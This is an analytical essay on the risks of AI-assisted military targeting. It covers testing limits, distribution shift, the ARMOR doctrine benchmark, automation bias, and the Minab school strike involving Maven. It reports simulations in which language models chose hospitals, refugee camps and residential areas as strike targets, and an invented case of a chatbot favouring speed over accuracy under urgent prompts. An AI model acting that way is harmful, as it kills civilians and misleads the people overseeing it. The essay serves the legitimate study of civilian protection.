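When software picks the plan with the lowest forecast of civilian deaths, that forecast tends to be too low, even if the forecasts are right on average. Suppose ten plans would each kill two civilians, but random errors make the forecasts range from one to three. The software picks a plan with a forecast of one, and twice as many civilians die as the commander expected. The more plans the software compares, the more likely it is to find one that only looks safe. Staff should therefore make a new forecast for the chosen plan,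 using different data, before anyone approves it.

Other harms are left out of the quantity being minimised. To score the strikes in the simulations, Drinkall averaged the civilian deaths in three past attacks on each type of target. The average was 10 for a power facility and 30 for a railway station. These values were meant only for comparing models, but a planning system that minimised them would rank the power facility as the less harmful target. Suppose that facility powers the pumps that supply 200,000 people with clean water, and that one in 2,000 of them dies in the following months because the pumps have stopped. That adds 100 deaths away from the site. The power facility is then by far the more harmful target, unless an attack on the railway station has similar effects.

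Akay and colleagues suggest that designers could divide harm into physical, functional, economic, psychological and social categories. Each category would need its own weight. A forecast of disease after a power cut will be much less certain than a forecast of blast damage, but leaving such harm out amounts to guessing that it is zero. A commander who saw even a range as wide as 20 to 300 deaths would know that the strike with the lowest score might be the worst available. A buyer could require suppliers to list every harm their cost function omits, and to make the software refer the decision to a person whenever a target supplies civilians with water or power.

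## Testing a system whose failures are not yet known

Any rule about how certain a force must be before it strikes depends on the system's error rate, which a buyer usually gets from tests. But testers only see how the system behaves in the situations they thought to try. The force will use it somewhere else, against an enemy who adapts, and probably after several software updates.

### Three thousand clean trials

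Suppose a detector gets through n trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a system completes n trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This approximation holds for small failure rates, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean trials, testers can say with the same confidence that the system fails less than once in 100. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, or about 4,700 trials if one of them fails. On the commuter road in the earlier example, the detector had to wrongly flag no more than one civilian vehicle in 11,000.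 Demonstrating that would take 33,000 clean trials on civilian vehicles, which is feasible with recorded video but hardly with live weapons.

The trials also have to be independent. If testers use 3,000 video frames that show only 30 trucks, and the detector gets each truck either right in every frame or wrong in every frame, they have run only 30 independent trials. A result with no failures then shows only that the failure rate is below about 10 percent.

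A system that fails once in 1,000 trials will still pass the 3,000-trial test one time in 20. When developers test many versions, some can therefore pass by luck. According to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, more than 1,500 algorithms were candidates in 2021–22 and only two dozen were kept for use in Ukraine. The review doesn't explain how the developers chose. But if 1,500 algorithms all failed once in 1,000 trials and each took that test, about 75 would pass. The finalists need a second test on data that nobody used to pick them.

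### One school bus in ten

A single accuracy figure can hide the most important error. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the law professor Charles Trumbull imagines a drone that targets armoured vehicles and identifies them with 99 percent accuracy, but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle.

Trumbull's testers know that the drone can make mistakes with school buses, but real testers might not. If their 3,000 test vehicles included ten school buses, there would be a 35 percent chance that the drone got all ten right. Somebody would first have to think of testing school buses, and the testers would then need about 30 of them to be 95 percent sure of seeing at least one mistake.

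Nobody can list every such category in advance, because image recognition fails in ways people don't expect. Kwik (2025) mentions an experiment that illustrates this in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems*, a paper for the Asser Institute. Researchers laid a grey texture over a picture of a tabby cat, and image classifiers called it an elephant, while people still saw a cat.

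Trumbull proposes restricting how the drone is used. A commander could send it out only at night, when school buses are usually empty, and program it to stay 500 feet away from schools. For strikes on real armoured vehicles in a town, the operator could fit a smaller munition. These precautions are sensible and do not require fixing the detector, but they assume that buses keep to a peacetime timetable. In a war, a town may evacuate families by bus at night because drones are less likely to see them.

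### When the war changes the town

The 3/n rule holds only for the mix of situations that the testers sampled. A difference between that mix and the conditions in which a force uses the system is called distribution shift. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles on dry roads and 50 in 1,000 in snow. Testers who worked in summer will report a rate of 1 in 1,000. If a fifth of the vehicles on the winter front are in snow, the real rate there is about 11 in 1,000.

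*Point, click, destroy* reports that snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets caused trouble for image-recognition algorithms in Ukraine. Training a single algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, so developers can't quickly produce a new one for each season.

The software may give no sign that anything is wrong. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an exercise in which an algorithm was right 25 percent of the time, though its reported confidence was 90 percent. An official named Simpson blamed the training data. A force that required 90 percent confidence would have accepted those results.

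War changes how civilians live more than it changes military equipment such as tanks, so a program that identifies fighters by their behavior can become less accurate once war begins. Suppose that in peacetime a program flags people who often pass an enemy base. It flags 90 of 100 fighters and 200 of 10,000 civilians, so about 31 percent of its flags are right. Then a bridge is destroyed, and the road past the base becomes the only way to the market. The unchanged program still flags the same 90 fighters, but it now flags 4,000 civilians too, so only about 2 percent of its flags are right.

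Displaced families cause a different error. When they move into a warehouse that has stood empty for a year, trucks arrive after dark and people carry things inside. To software that learned what is normal from peacetime images, the warehouse looks much like the community centre in the Airwars story.

Damaged buildings are harder to identify from above. A collapsed roof can bury the red cross that a refusal function is meant to detect, and a house that looks like a ruin may have people living in its cellar. An alert triggered by differences between new and old images will go off on every street after a week of shelling, and staff will probably ignore it. Since the attacker's strikes cause much of this damage, test results are likely to go out of date fastest where the fighting is heaviest.

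These cases are invented, though CNA found families sheltering in buildings that forces believed were empty. A force can catch some of these shifts without knowing who is a civilian. In the bridge example, the number of people flagged jumps from 290 to 4,090, which should prompt someone to suspend the program and ask what happened. Such a count would not reveal the shift in the warehouse example.

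Old information can mislead both people and software. On the first day of the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, a Tomahawk missile struck an elementary school in Minab. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12, according to UN and Iranian officials. The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guard naval base. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that the school had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. The analysis doesn't establish why the missile hit the school or whether software was involved. But a 2012 database entry that placed the building inside a military compound would have been correct at the time, and a test against equally old data would have confirmed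 it.

### Opponents and updates

Test results also become less reliable when an enemy adapts to the system. Testers can use random sampling to estimate how often a failure happens by chance, but an opponent who finds the weakness behind it can cause that failure every day. If fighters learn that a detector ignores bread vans, they will use them. The army may then retrain the detector to flag vans, which will put bakers in more danger than they faced with the version that was tested.

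Retraining also produces a new system, so strictly speaking the count of clean trials goes back to zero. Developers can easily rerun recorded images on the new version to check whether it still handles the old cases, but if they do this after every update, they will gradually tune the software to those images. Live trials with real sensors and real operators are slow to repeat, so a system with weekly updates may never complete 3,000 of them on one version.

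A buyer can learn little from the published accuracy figures for Maven. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*, citing Defense One, reports that a week into combat trials in December 2017, Maven's first algorithm identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy. Its accuracy had been about 60 percent a few days earlier, and the developers had updated it several times in between. Figures made public in 2024 put Maven's accuracy at about 60 percent, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps.

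The objects and conditions were probably different, so the figures don't show that Maven got worse. None of the figures separates missed objects from misidentified ones, so it is unclear how often the software mistook something civilian for something military. The comparison with analysts is more useful because it gives a commander some idea of what would happen without the software.

According to GZERO Media (2026), Maven has since incorporated large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, which raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day. ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that the Pentagon is extending Maven from intelligence to logistics, budgeting data and simulation. The accuracy figures from 2017 and 2024 measured object recognition, so they don't indicate what the language models do with the results.

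### Knowing the rule and following it

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models with 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, Marine Corps training material on the rules of engagement, and the US military's ethics regulation. Three families of language models drafted the questions from passages of these texts, and people checked each question against its source. In one question, an attack on a valuable target would probably cause 15 civilian casualties. The model has to choose one of three answers: any civilian casualties rule out the attack, the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions, or there is no restriction.

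Most models did well. Among the 20 with published scores, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 scored highest, at 95.4 percent, and Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1 percent. Guessing would give about 33 percent. Scores tended to be lower on moral reasoning and the treatment of detainees. Refusals were rare, and no model refused more than nine questions.

Drinkall tested what models do when they manage a crisis themselves. Two of the models in his simulations have the same names as models in ARMOR, but neither paper identifies the exact versions.

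| Model | Doctrine questions correct | Simulated crises with at least one strike on a civilian target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | About one third |
| Gemini 2.5 | 94.1% | About one sixth |
| LLaMA-3.1 | Not tested | About two thirds |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 each answered about 19 out of 20 doctrine questions correctly, but both chose targets such as hospitals, refugee camps or residential areas in some of their test crises. The differences between the two models are too small to rank them on either test.

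One reason is that the questions supply much of what the model would otherwise have to work out. They name the relevant doctrine, state how many civilians are at risk and include the right answer. In a crisis, the model has to notice that a rule applies while it is also pursuing a country's aims. Often it would also have to establish facts that legal knowledge can't provide, such as who is inside a building.

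Another reason is that short tests miss rare choices. Each crisis allowed up to 252 actions, and even LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target only about once in 70, so a test of 20 separate decisions would usually find no such choices. Behaviour also got worse over time. The average civilian death toll that Drinkall assigned to strikes on civilian and dual-use targets rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so an evaluation that stopped after four turns would have missed this increase.

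The simulations may exaggerate the problem. Half of the 30 available actions were strikes, which Drinkall warns may have encouraged aggression. A player choosing at random would have hit about 42 civilian targets per crisis, so even LLaMA-3.1 mostly avoided them. There was also no human comparison group. Soldiers who know the rules sometimes break them too, which is one reason armies test soldiers in exercises as well as exams.

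Johns and colleagues suggest using ARMOR to screen models before the military buys them, but caution that a high score does not show readiness for autonomous use. A sensible compromise would be to use it only to reject models. A model that gets a fifth of the doctrine questions wrong should not be used in targeting, and even one that gets 95 percent right still needs testing in long simulations with realistic pressure. ARMOR also counts every refusal as a failure, because all its questions are legitimate, so an army would need a separate test of whether a model refuses an unlawful order.

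*ASIMOV*, a more ambitious programme from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, aims to measure both how ethically difficult a use of autonomy is and how ready a given system is for it. That is a good idea, since a drone could be ready to patrol open sea but far from ready for a city. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts that December, and Duality AI (2025), a simulation company, said the following May that it was working with two of the teams. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, compares the intended result to the technology readiness levels that engineers have used since the 1970s, and says the programme will last 24 months. If work began around the time of the announcement, it should finish around the end of 2026. It is unclear whether the programme has produced a benchmark that a buyer could use.

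### Legal review of a system that changes

States also use test results in the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons. They often treat this review as a single check shortly before adoption, but some review a weapon more than once. Britain reviews weapons at key milestones in procurement, and Australia reviews modified weapons again. A 2023 US directive requires a new review of an autonomous weapon if changes to its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside what the earlier review approved.

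A bigger warhead is an obvious change to a weapon, but software can change in thousands of small steps, none of which seems to justify a review. If a system keeps learning in the field, its approval may be out of date as soon as the army starts using it. The army can avoid that by freezing the model, but then the model can't adapt to changes in the enemy's behavior.

Kwik points out that freezing the model leaves a second problem. He imagines a drone that has passed extensive tests, including some with people in regional dress. In one region it kills several civilians because it misreads a traditional clothing pattern seen from a particular angle. The drone had this fault from the start, and neither it nor its surroundings have changed, so most rules on repeat reviews would not apply, even though the army now knows something that might have altered the original decision. Belgium's procedure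 comes closer to covering this case, because it calls for a new evaluation when relevant information appears after the first.

Kwik concedes that a duty to keep reviewing a weapon after adoption is hard to find in Article 36. Many lawyers also read the article as covering only the normal use expected at the time of the review. Under that reading, Trumbull's drone could pass review if the army expected to use it only at night.

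### Iterative assessment

Kwik proposes that armies treat approval as provisional. Reviewers first approve the system on the evidence they have, accepting that it may contain faults nobody has found. Once it is in use, the army collects data on whom the system harms, without waiting for complaints. The software can log every input and output, like a flight recorder. Units share their reports with each other and with headquarters, and commanders change how they use the system as soon as a pattern appears. The reports also go back to the legal reviewers, who can add restrictions or withdraw their approval.

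Sharing reports between units makes the biggest difference in the drone case. Suppose tests suggested one misidentification in 1,000 attacks, and ten platoons each carry out 50 attacks in a month and make one such mistake. Any one platoon could attribute its mistake to bad luck, but together they have made ten mistakes in 500 attacks, 20 times the rate the tests suggested. If the army had decided in advance to ground the drones after the third mistake in the region, it would have prevented the other seven. Drones that performed as well as in the tests would make three or more mistakes in 500 attacks less than 2 percent of the time, so the rule would seldom ground a good system.

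Commanders would know that the drones were killing local civilians, but not that a clothing pattern was the cause. Kwik therefore wants them to act on the broadest plausible explanation. One platoon might stop using the drone, another might use it only after checking that no local civilians are in the area, and a third might keep it for defence in places without local civilians. A commander who guessed that distinctive clothing was the cause, and launched whenever nobody was wearing it, would be acting on an unverified theory.

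In Kwik's second invented case, officers use a chatbot to help analyse targets. Under pressure, they phrase their requests urgently, which makes the model favour speed over accuracy. After a month, a non-governmental organisation finds that many of the approved targets were civilians. Kwik thinks the army should suspend the chatbot at once. Even if engineers find the cause, he would rather withdraw it for extensive testing than tell officers to avoid certain words, because a model that reacts to urgency may also react to anger or despair.

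The choice of remedy affects how much of the original test evidence still applies. If an army keeps the drones out of a region, the model stays the same and the old trials still count for the places where the drones continue to fly. If developers retrain the model to recognise the clothing, they may fix that fault but introduce another, and they have to restart the count of trials from zero. For an urgent problem, a restriction is usually the better first step.

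The obvious objection to Kwik's method is that the army learns from failures that have already killed people. Kwik accepts that his method doesn't prevent the first failures. He wants commanders to act before formal re-review, which he expects to take longer than the month in which his two invented cases unfold. He compares provisional approval to the certification of drugs. Unlike people in a drug trial, however, the civilians under the drones have not agreed to take part, and often nobody checks what happened to them, as doctors do when they monitor trial participants for side effects. Armies may also field systems earlier if they can call the approval provisional. Kwik assumes that users act in good faith and have completed all the normal tests first, both of which are strong assumptions in wartime.

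The objection is strongest against an army that uses iterative assessment instead of careful testing. Faults that appear only in the field will exist whether or not anyone looks for them, and without the reports the drones would have made all ten mistakes and probably more. An army can also learn from errors that harm nobody. It could run a new system silently for several months, recording its recommendations while staff choose targets without seeing them, and then investigate where the two differed. US Army doctrine already calls for units to learn from near misses. A silent trial might well have exposed the clothing problem, but it would be less likely to expose the chatbot's problem, since officers who aren't relying on the answers have less reason to sound urgent.

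Armies would also have to get much better at looking for civilian harm. Kwik cites research by Hathaway and Khan, who found that American assessments after strikes often have too few resources and concentrate on whether the attack achieved its military purpose. The law also gives commanders a reason not to look. By Kwik's account, a commander who never learned of a risk lacks the guilty mind needed for criminal liability, even if the risk was technically knowable. A commander who reads every report and keeps using the system is therefore more exposed to prosecution than one who collects no reports. An army could reduce that incentive by having the software file its logs automatically and by grounding any system whose reports on civilian harm stop arriving.

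## What human review adds

Even a well-tested system will sometimes propose a civilian as a target, and armies generally rely on a person to catch the error. The New Indian Express reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of U.S. Central Command, has said AI helps his staff process large amounts of information quickly, while humans make the final decision about what to attack and when. But human review protects civilians only when the reviewer rejects wrong targets, which takes time and usually some information that the software did not use.

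In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, the legal researcher Renato Wolf (2025) defines the detection rate as the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 of them are civilian. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the mistakes leave ten civilian targets on the list, and reviewers who catch 10 percent leave 45, but in both cases the army could truthfully claim that a human approved every strike.

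### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can lower the detection rate even when reviewers have plenty of time. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) tested for it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after seeing advice from a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. A one-day introduction to AI might therefore make military operators more trusting of it, but this is a guess, because the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone.

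Holbrook and colleagues (2024) used a simulated drone task in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants briefly saw a series of images marked as friend or enemy, then saw one again without its mark and decided whether to fire. A robot agreed or disagreed with their decision, and they could then change it. The researchers had warned them that the robot could be wrong, and its advice was actually random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer about 60 percent of the time. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to close to chance.

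Holbrook's participants made their own decisions before they saw the software's answer, and most of the time they still gave way when it disagreed. People sometimes suggest this procedure for reviewers, but a stronger rule would also record the first answer and send any disagreement to a second person, so that the reviewer can't settle it by backing down.

The participants were not soldiers choosing real targets. They had only glimpsed the images and couldn't look anything up, so they had little evidence of their own to rely on. Random advice is also unusual. If a real system is right 95 times out of 100, agreeing with it is usually sensible, and a reviewer who has agreed with it all week may find it hard to notice all six mistakes in a list of 120. Both experiments show that people can defer too much, but we can't use either to predict what share of mistakes reviewers would catch in a military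 headquarters.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

The strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school is the best-documented case of many people approving a wrong target in a process that used AI. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of what is known about the findings comes from unnamed officials and others who spoke to Bloomberg. The Los Angeles Times also ran Bloomberg's reporting, as *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) in June and *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) in September.

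The US targeting database still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, although by 2017 it was walled off from the neighbouring base and had separate entrances. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to the targeting database. The analyst also told one other person, according to the New York Times. Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the entry.

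In February 2026 the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening assault on Iran, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Negotiations had collapsed shortly before, leaving staff only days to assess and approve the target list, according to The New Indian Express. They entered the Minab site into Maven with other candidates, and it came out as a recommended first-day target. In earlier conflicts, staff had needed hours to prepare such lists, including judging how each target served the operation's objectives. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes.

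Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposal further, and confidence that the site was military stayed high throughout. The officials said some Central Command personnel expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Nobody from the command's civilian-harm team looked at the site. Cuts had reduced that team from ten people to one, and the command had decided not to involve it in planning. The team's review had become routine but was not mandatory. The officials were unsure whether a review by the team would have raised doubts about the site.

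Two Tomahawk missiles hit the school and its grounds. Counts of the dead differ:

| Source | Total killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| UN and Iranian officials, in March | At least 168 | More than 100 under 12 |
| Minab's prosecutor, in April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| Bloomberg, in June | Nearly 200 | About 120 |
| Bloomberg, in September | More than 150 | At least 123 |

The March figures come from Livingstone. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) gives the prosecutor's breakdown, which includes the pupils, 26 teachers, one teacher's unborn child, seven parents, a bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The counts of children differ much less than the totals.

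Old imagery does not fully explain the mistake. According to the New York Times, targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier. If so, it presumably dated from about 2019, when the wall was already up and the playground was visible. Either nobody looked closely at the imagery, or the people who did already believed the site was a naval facility and interpreted what they saw accordingly. Confirmation bias of this kind also contributed to the 2021 Kabul strike.

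Adding reviewers did not help much either. Suppose five people check each target in turn and each misses half of the mistakes. If they make their errors independently, only one mistake in 32 gets past all five on average. If they all rely on the same database entry, they may all miss the same mistakes, so half still get past. The last four reviews then catch nothing new but make people more confident in the target.

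### Old data or fast software

Former senior intelligence officials blame long-standing gaps in how the Pentagon maintains its target data. The main database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in changes by hand. Congress's auditors found in 2020 that it could not meet current needs, and its more automated replacement is years behind schedule. In the mid-2010s, some entries for countries such as Syria were 10 or 20 years old. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the US needed more than a year to update the critical information on several thousand targets there. If the former officials are right, Central Command could have bombed the school even without AI.

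Critics are more concerned about speed and trust in software. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions. The officials involved in the inquiry also said that some staff relied too much on Maven and that the size of the opening assault left too little time to finalise targets.

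Each account is probably right about part of the failure. The wrong entry put the school on the list, and the rush left fewer chances to remove it. But reviewers had also missed the error several times in peacetime, when they didn't have to produce 1,000 targets within days. More time in February would have helped only if someone had used it to check evidence other than the entry.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran judged the failure more harshly, concluding that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this went beyond negligence. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times. The finding is not binding. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and a senior official told Bloomberg that the United States does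 not target civilians.

The full inquiry might show how much each cause contributed. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that by March an initial review had found US forces likely responsible. Officials say the full report has been nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon says the investigation is still going on. In October, sources described plans to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the armed services committee within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks to force its release.

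### The check nobody ordered

Palantir denies that Maven was at fault. A spokesperson said the company "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for data quality. They added that users of tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from how the contract describes them. Nobody has explained why Central Command staff thought Maven would catch stale intelligence. In 2025, Palantir had publicly demonstrated a search for schools near a proposed target, which may have encouraged the idea, but there is no evidence that it did.

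If Palantir's account is correct, staff were relying on a safeguard that did not exist because nobody had specified it. Believing in a missing safeguard can be worse than knowing it is missing, because analysts who know that the software ignores a record's age have a reason to check the date, but if they assume the software has checked it, they will probably move on to the next target.

An army can look for such gaps before a war. It could ask operators to list everything they believe the software checks, then compare their lists with the specification. It could also load a training version with records it knows are wrong, such as a clinic labeled as a barracks, and see whether the software or a person flags the errors. The screen that shows a target should list both the checks the software has made and those it has not.

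The software has to compare a target's label with other evidence. Displaying the date of the last review would not be enough. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times after 2019, so its record might have looked reasonably fresh. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing labels with public sources such as Google Maps and having a person look into any mismatch. The Pentagon announced an effort along these lines in June 2026. Comparing the target list with the no-strike list would be a weaker check, because MIDB is the national database for both. If nobody had recorded the school, it would be missing from the no-strike list too.

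After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work said the functions have already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it rests on one unnamed source, and no figures are public on how many bad records the functions miss or how often they raise false alarms. A buyer should require both figures and share them with operators. Otherwise, staff who had assumed that Maven had a check may now assume that the check is perfect.

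### Wolf's precautions

Wolf argues that the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target applies at every stage where a mistake could put a civilian on the target list. These stages include deciding who may lawfully be attacked, choosing whether software or people should classify potential targets, choosing the features to look for, making each classification, and finding the right person or object before the attack. Most discussion of human review instead concerns the person at the end of the process, such as how much time they have or how biased they are.

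Wolf's main example is Lavender, as the Israeli magazine *+972* described it in 2024. The software reportedly rated most residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, using signs such as frequent changes of phone or address. Israel disputes the account, and Wolf uses it only as an illustration. These signs are proxies, and none of them makes anyone a lawful target. Wolf thinks an army should first establish how often people who show them are civilians.

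He calls this figure the rate of false positives, but he defines that rate as the share of civilians whom the software wrongly flags, while in his examples it is the share of flagged people who are civilians. The two shares can differ greatly when fighters are rare, as with the detector on the commuter road. Reviewers need the second one to know how many of the proposals they should expect to reject.

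Lowering that figure has military drawbacks. In one of Wolf's examples, a person who shows every sign is a militant with 99 percent probability, but only half of all militants show every sign, so a strict cut-off would miss the other half. A looser one would catch more militants but also flag more civilians. Wolf reads "feasible" as allowing commanders to weigh such drawbacks against the civilians a precaution would save. If two in ten proposals are wrong, halving the errors saves 100 people from wrongful classification in every 1,000 proposals, which could justify a delay. If only one in 100 is wrong, halving them saves five, and Wolf thinks the delay may not be required.

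Wolf distinguishes two ways a reviewer can catch a mistake. In a plausibility test, the reviewer looks at some of the data the software used and judges whether the proposal seems right. Reconstructing the whole calculation would be unrealistic in wartime. The reviewer can also check something the software has not used. With Lavender, staff reportedly confirmed only that the person was male, since the armed groups had no known female operatives. That check is quick and would catch nearly every woman on the list, but it does not protect a civilian man whose phone habits resemble a militant's.

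The second kind of check is less prone to automation bias because the reviewer must find a fact instead of deciding whether to agree with the software. At Minab, a recent photograph or a public map might have been enough. Wolf offers no experiments testing either method, and he expects the results to depend on training, working hours, available time and how well reviewers understand the software.

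### Two minutes per target

The time available limits which of these precautions an army can use. The number of targets that a team can review is

reviewers × hours each × 60 ÷ minutes per target

Suppose a civilian-harm team has three days to review 1,000 targets and each member works 12 hours a day. A team of ten, the size of Central Command's before the cuts, could spend almost 22 minutes on each target. A team of one could spend about two minutes, less than the analyst had in the Airwars story.

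| Precaution | When staff carry it out | Likely to fit into two minutes? |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how often proposals are wrong | Before the campaign | Uses no review time |
| Choose better features or a stricter cut-off | Before the campaign | Uses no review time |
| Plausibility test | For each target | Only as a glance |
| Check a fact the software did not use | For each target | Yes, if the fact is already on the screen |
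| Confirm the identity and location of the target | Shortly before the attack | Rarely for a person, more often for a building |

Wolf's emphasis on the earlier stages therefore makes most sense when reviewers are short of time. But better features and cut-offs would not have corrected the Minab entry, because the error was in the record of a single building and somebody had to look at that building to find it.

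Staff can do most of this work for fixed sites long before a war. At 20 minutes each, checking 1,000 buildings takes about 333 hours, or roughly two months for one full-time analyst. The experience with North Korea suggests it would take longer in practice, since staff may first need new satellite images. Even so, the United States had about nine years between the wall's completion and the strike. People and vehicles are harder to check in advance, because a check from last month does not show who is in a car today.

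A commander could also argue that a 20-minute review was not feasible with one reviewer and 1,000 targets. Under Wolf's reading of the law, that argument might succeed, although the military chose both numbers. A government could prevent this argument by setting a minimum review time first, then limiting the target list to what reviewers can clear. If each target needs 20 minutes, one reviewer can clear 108 in three days. The force can attack only those 108, bring in nine more reviewers or start later.

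Software can help direct the reviewers' time. If a comparison with maps and recent images flags 50 of the 1,000 targets, a team of ten could spend an hour on each and finish in half a day. The other 950 would still need some attention because the comparison will miss some schools, but staff may stop looking at anything the software has not flagged.

An army also needs to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. In an exercise, it could mix 50 known civilian targets into a realistic list and count how many the reviewers reject. If they reject 40 when they have 20 minutes per target but only five when they have two minutes, the commander knows that the faster schedule made them miss 35 more. Airport security services test their screeners similarly, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. The army should plant targets only in exercises, because missing one on a live list could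 lead to a real strike.

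## Harm per strike and total harm

Good reviewers and civilian detectors reduce the harm from an average strike. But people in a war zone live through the whole campaign, and its toll is

civilian deaths = number of strikes × deaths per strike

AI can reduce the harm per strike while increasing total harm. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes a year, which kill 40 civilians, or 0.4 per strike. It buys software that halves the deaths per strike to 0.2. Because the software also finds targets much faster, the force now carries out 400 strikes a year, which kill 80 civilians, twice as many as before. The supplier can still truthfully advertise that the software halves civilian deaths per strike.

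Halving the deaths per strike lowers total deaths only if the number of strikes less than doubles. GZERO Media reported that language models raised Maven's capacity from about 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day. If strikes grew in the same proportion, deaths per strike would have to fall by 80 percent to keep total deaths from rising. Strikes will usually grow less than that, because a force also needs aircraft, munitions and permission.

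The additional strikes may also be against targets of less military value, sometimes on weaker evidence. A force with few analysts tends to attack its most important targets first. When software suggests more targets, the force can go on to attack less important ones.

The software can also add targets with few civilians nearby, which lowers the average deaths per strike without making any strike safer. Suppose the original 100 strikes still kill 40 civilians, and the software finds 300 more trucks on desert roads, where a strike kills 0.1 civilians on average. Total deaths rise to 70, while deaths per strike fall from 0.4 to 0.175. A supplier who claims credit for a falling average should therefore have to compare strikes on similar targets in similar places.

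### When more strikes could save lives

Striking more often could still be the less deadly choice if it ends the war sooner, since civilians also die from enemy attacks, ground fighting, hunger and disease. Extra strikes save lives overall if

months saved × other civilian deaths per month > extra deaths from strikes

In the first example, the extra strikes kill 40 more civilians. If other causes kill 20 civilians a month, the war has to end more than two months sooner to make up for that. If they kill two a month, it has to end more than 20 months sooner, which is impossible for a war that would have lasted a year.

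A government that makes this argument should state before the campaign how many months it expects to save and why fewer strikes would not save as many. Afterwards, it needs a count of deaths from the other causes and a credible estimate of how long the war would otherwise have lasted. The estimate is the hard part because nobody can observe how the war would have gone otherwise. A count of destroyed targets is not a substitute, because an opponent may replace the equipment or recruit relatives of the dead.

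### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis that Airwars published with The Intercept, compares US strikes in Somalia before and after Project Maven's software reached an airbase there in December 2017. The date comes from Katrina Manson's book on Maven. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the figures, from which the last row follows by division:

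| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike, at least | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people. Of the 54 additional deaths, therefore, about 35 came from more strikes and 19 from more deaths per strike.

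The evidence that strikes became more dangerous is weak. One in seven of 64 strikes is only about nine harmful strikes, and if the underlying risk had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap this large in roughly one comparison in four. The counts have also changed over time. The Intercept reported in *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) that Airwars' minimum count for the whole period since 2007 was 71 deaths. Airwars now counts more than that for the two years after Maven's arrival. If later research added more deaths to one period than to the other, the comparison would change.

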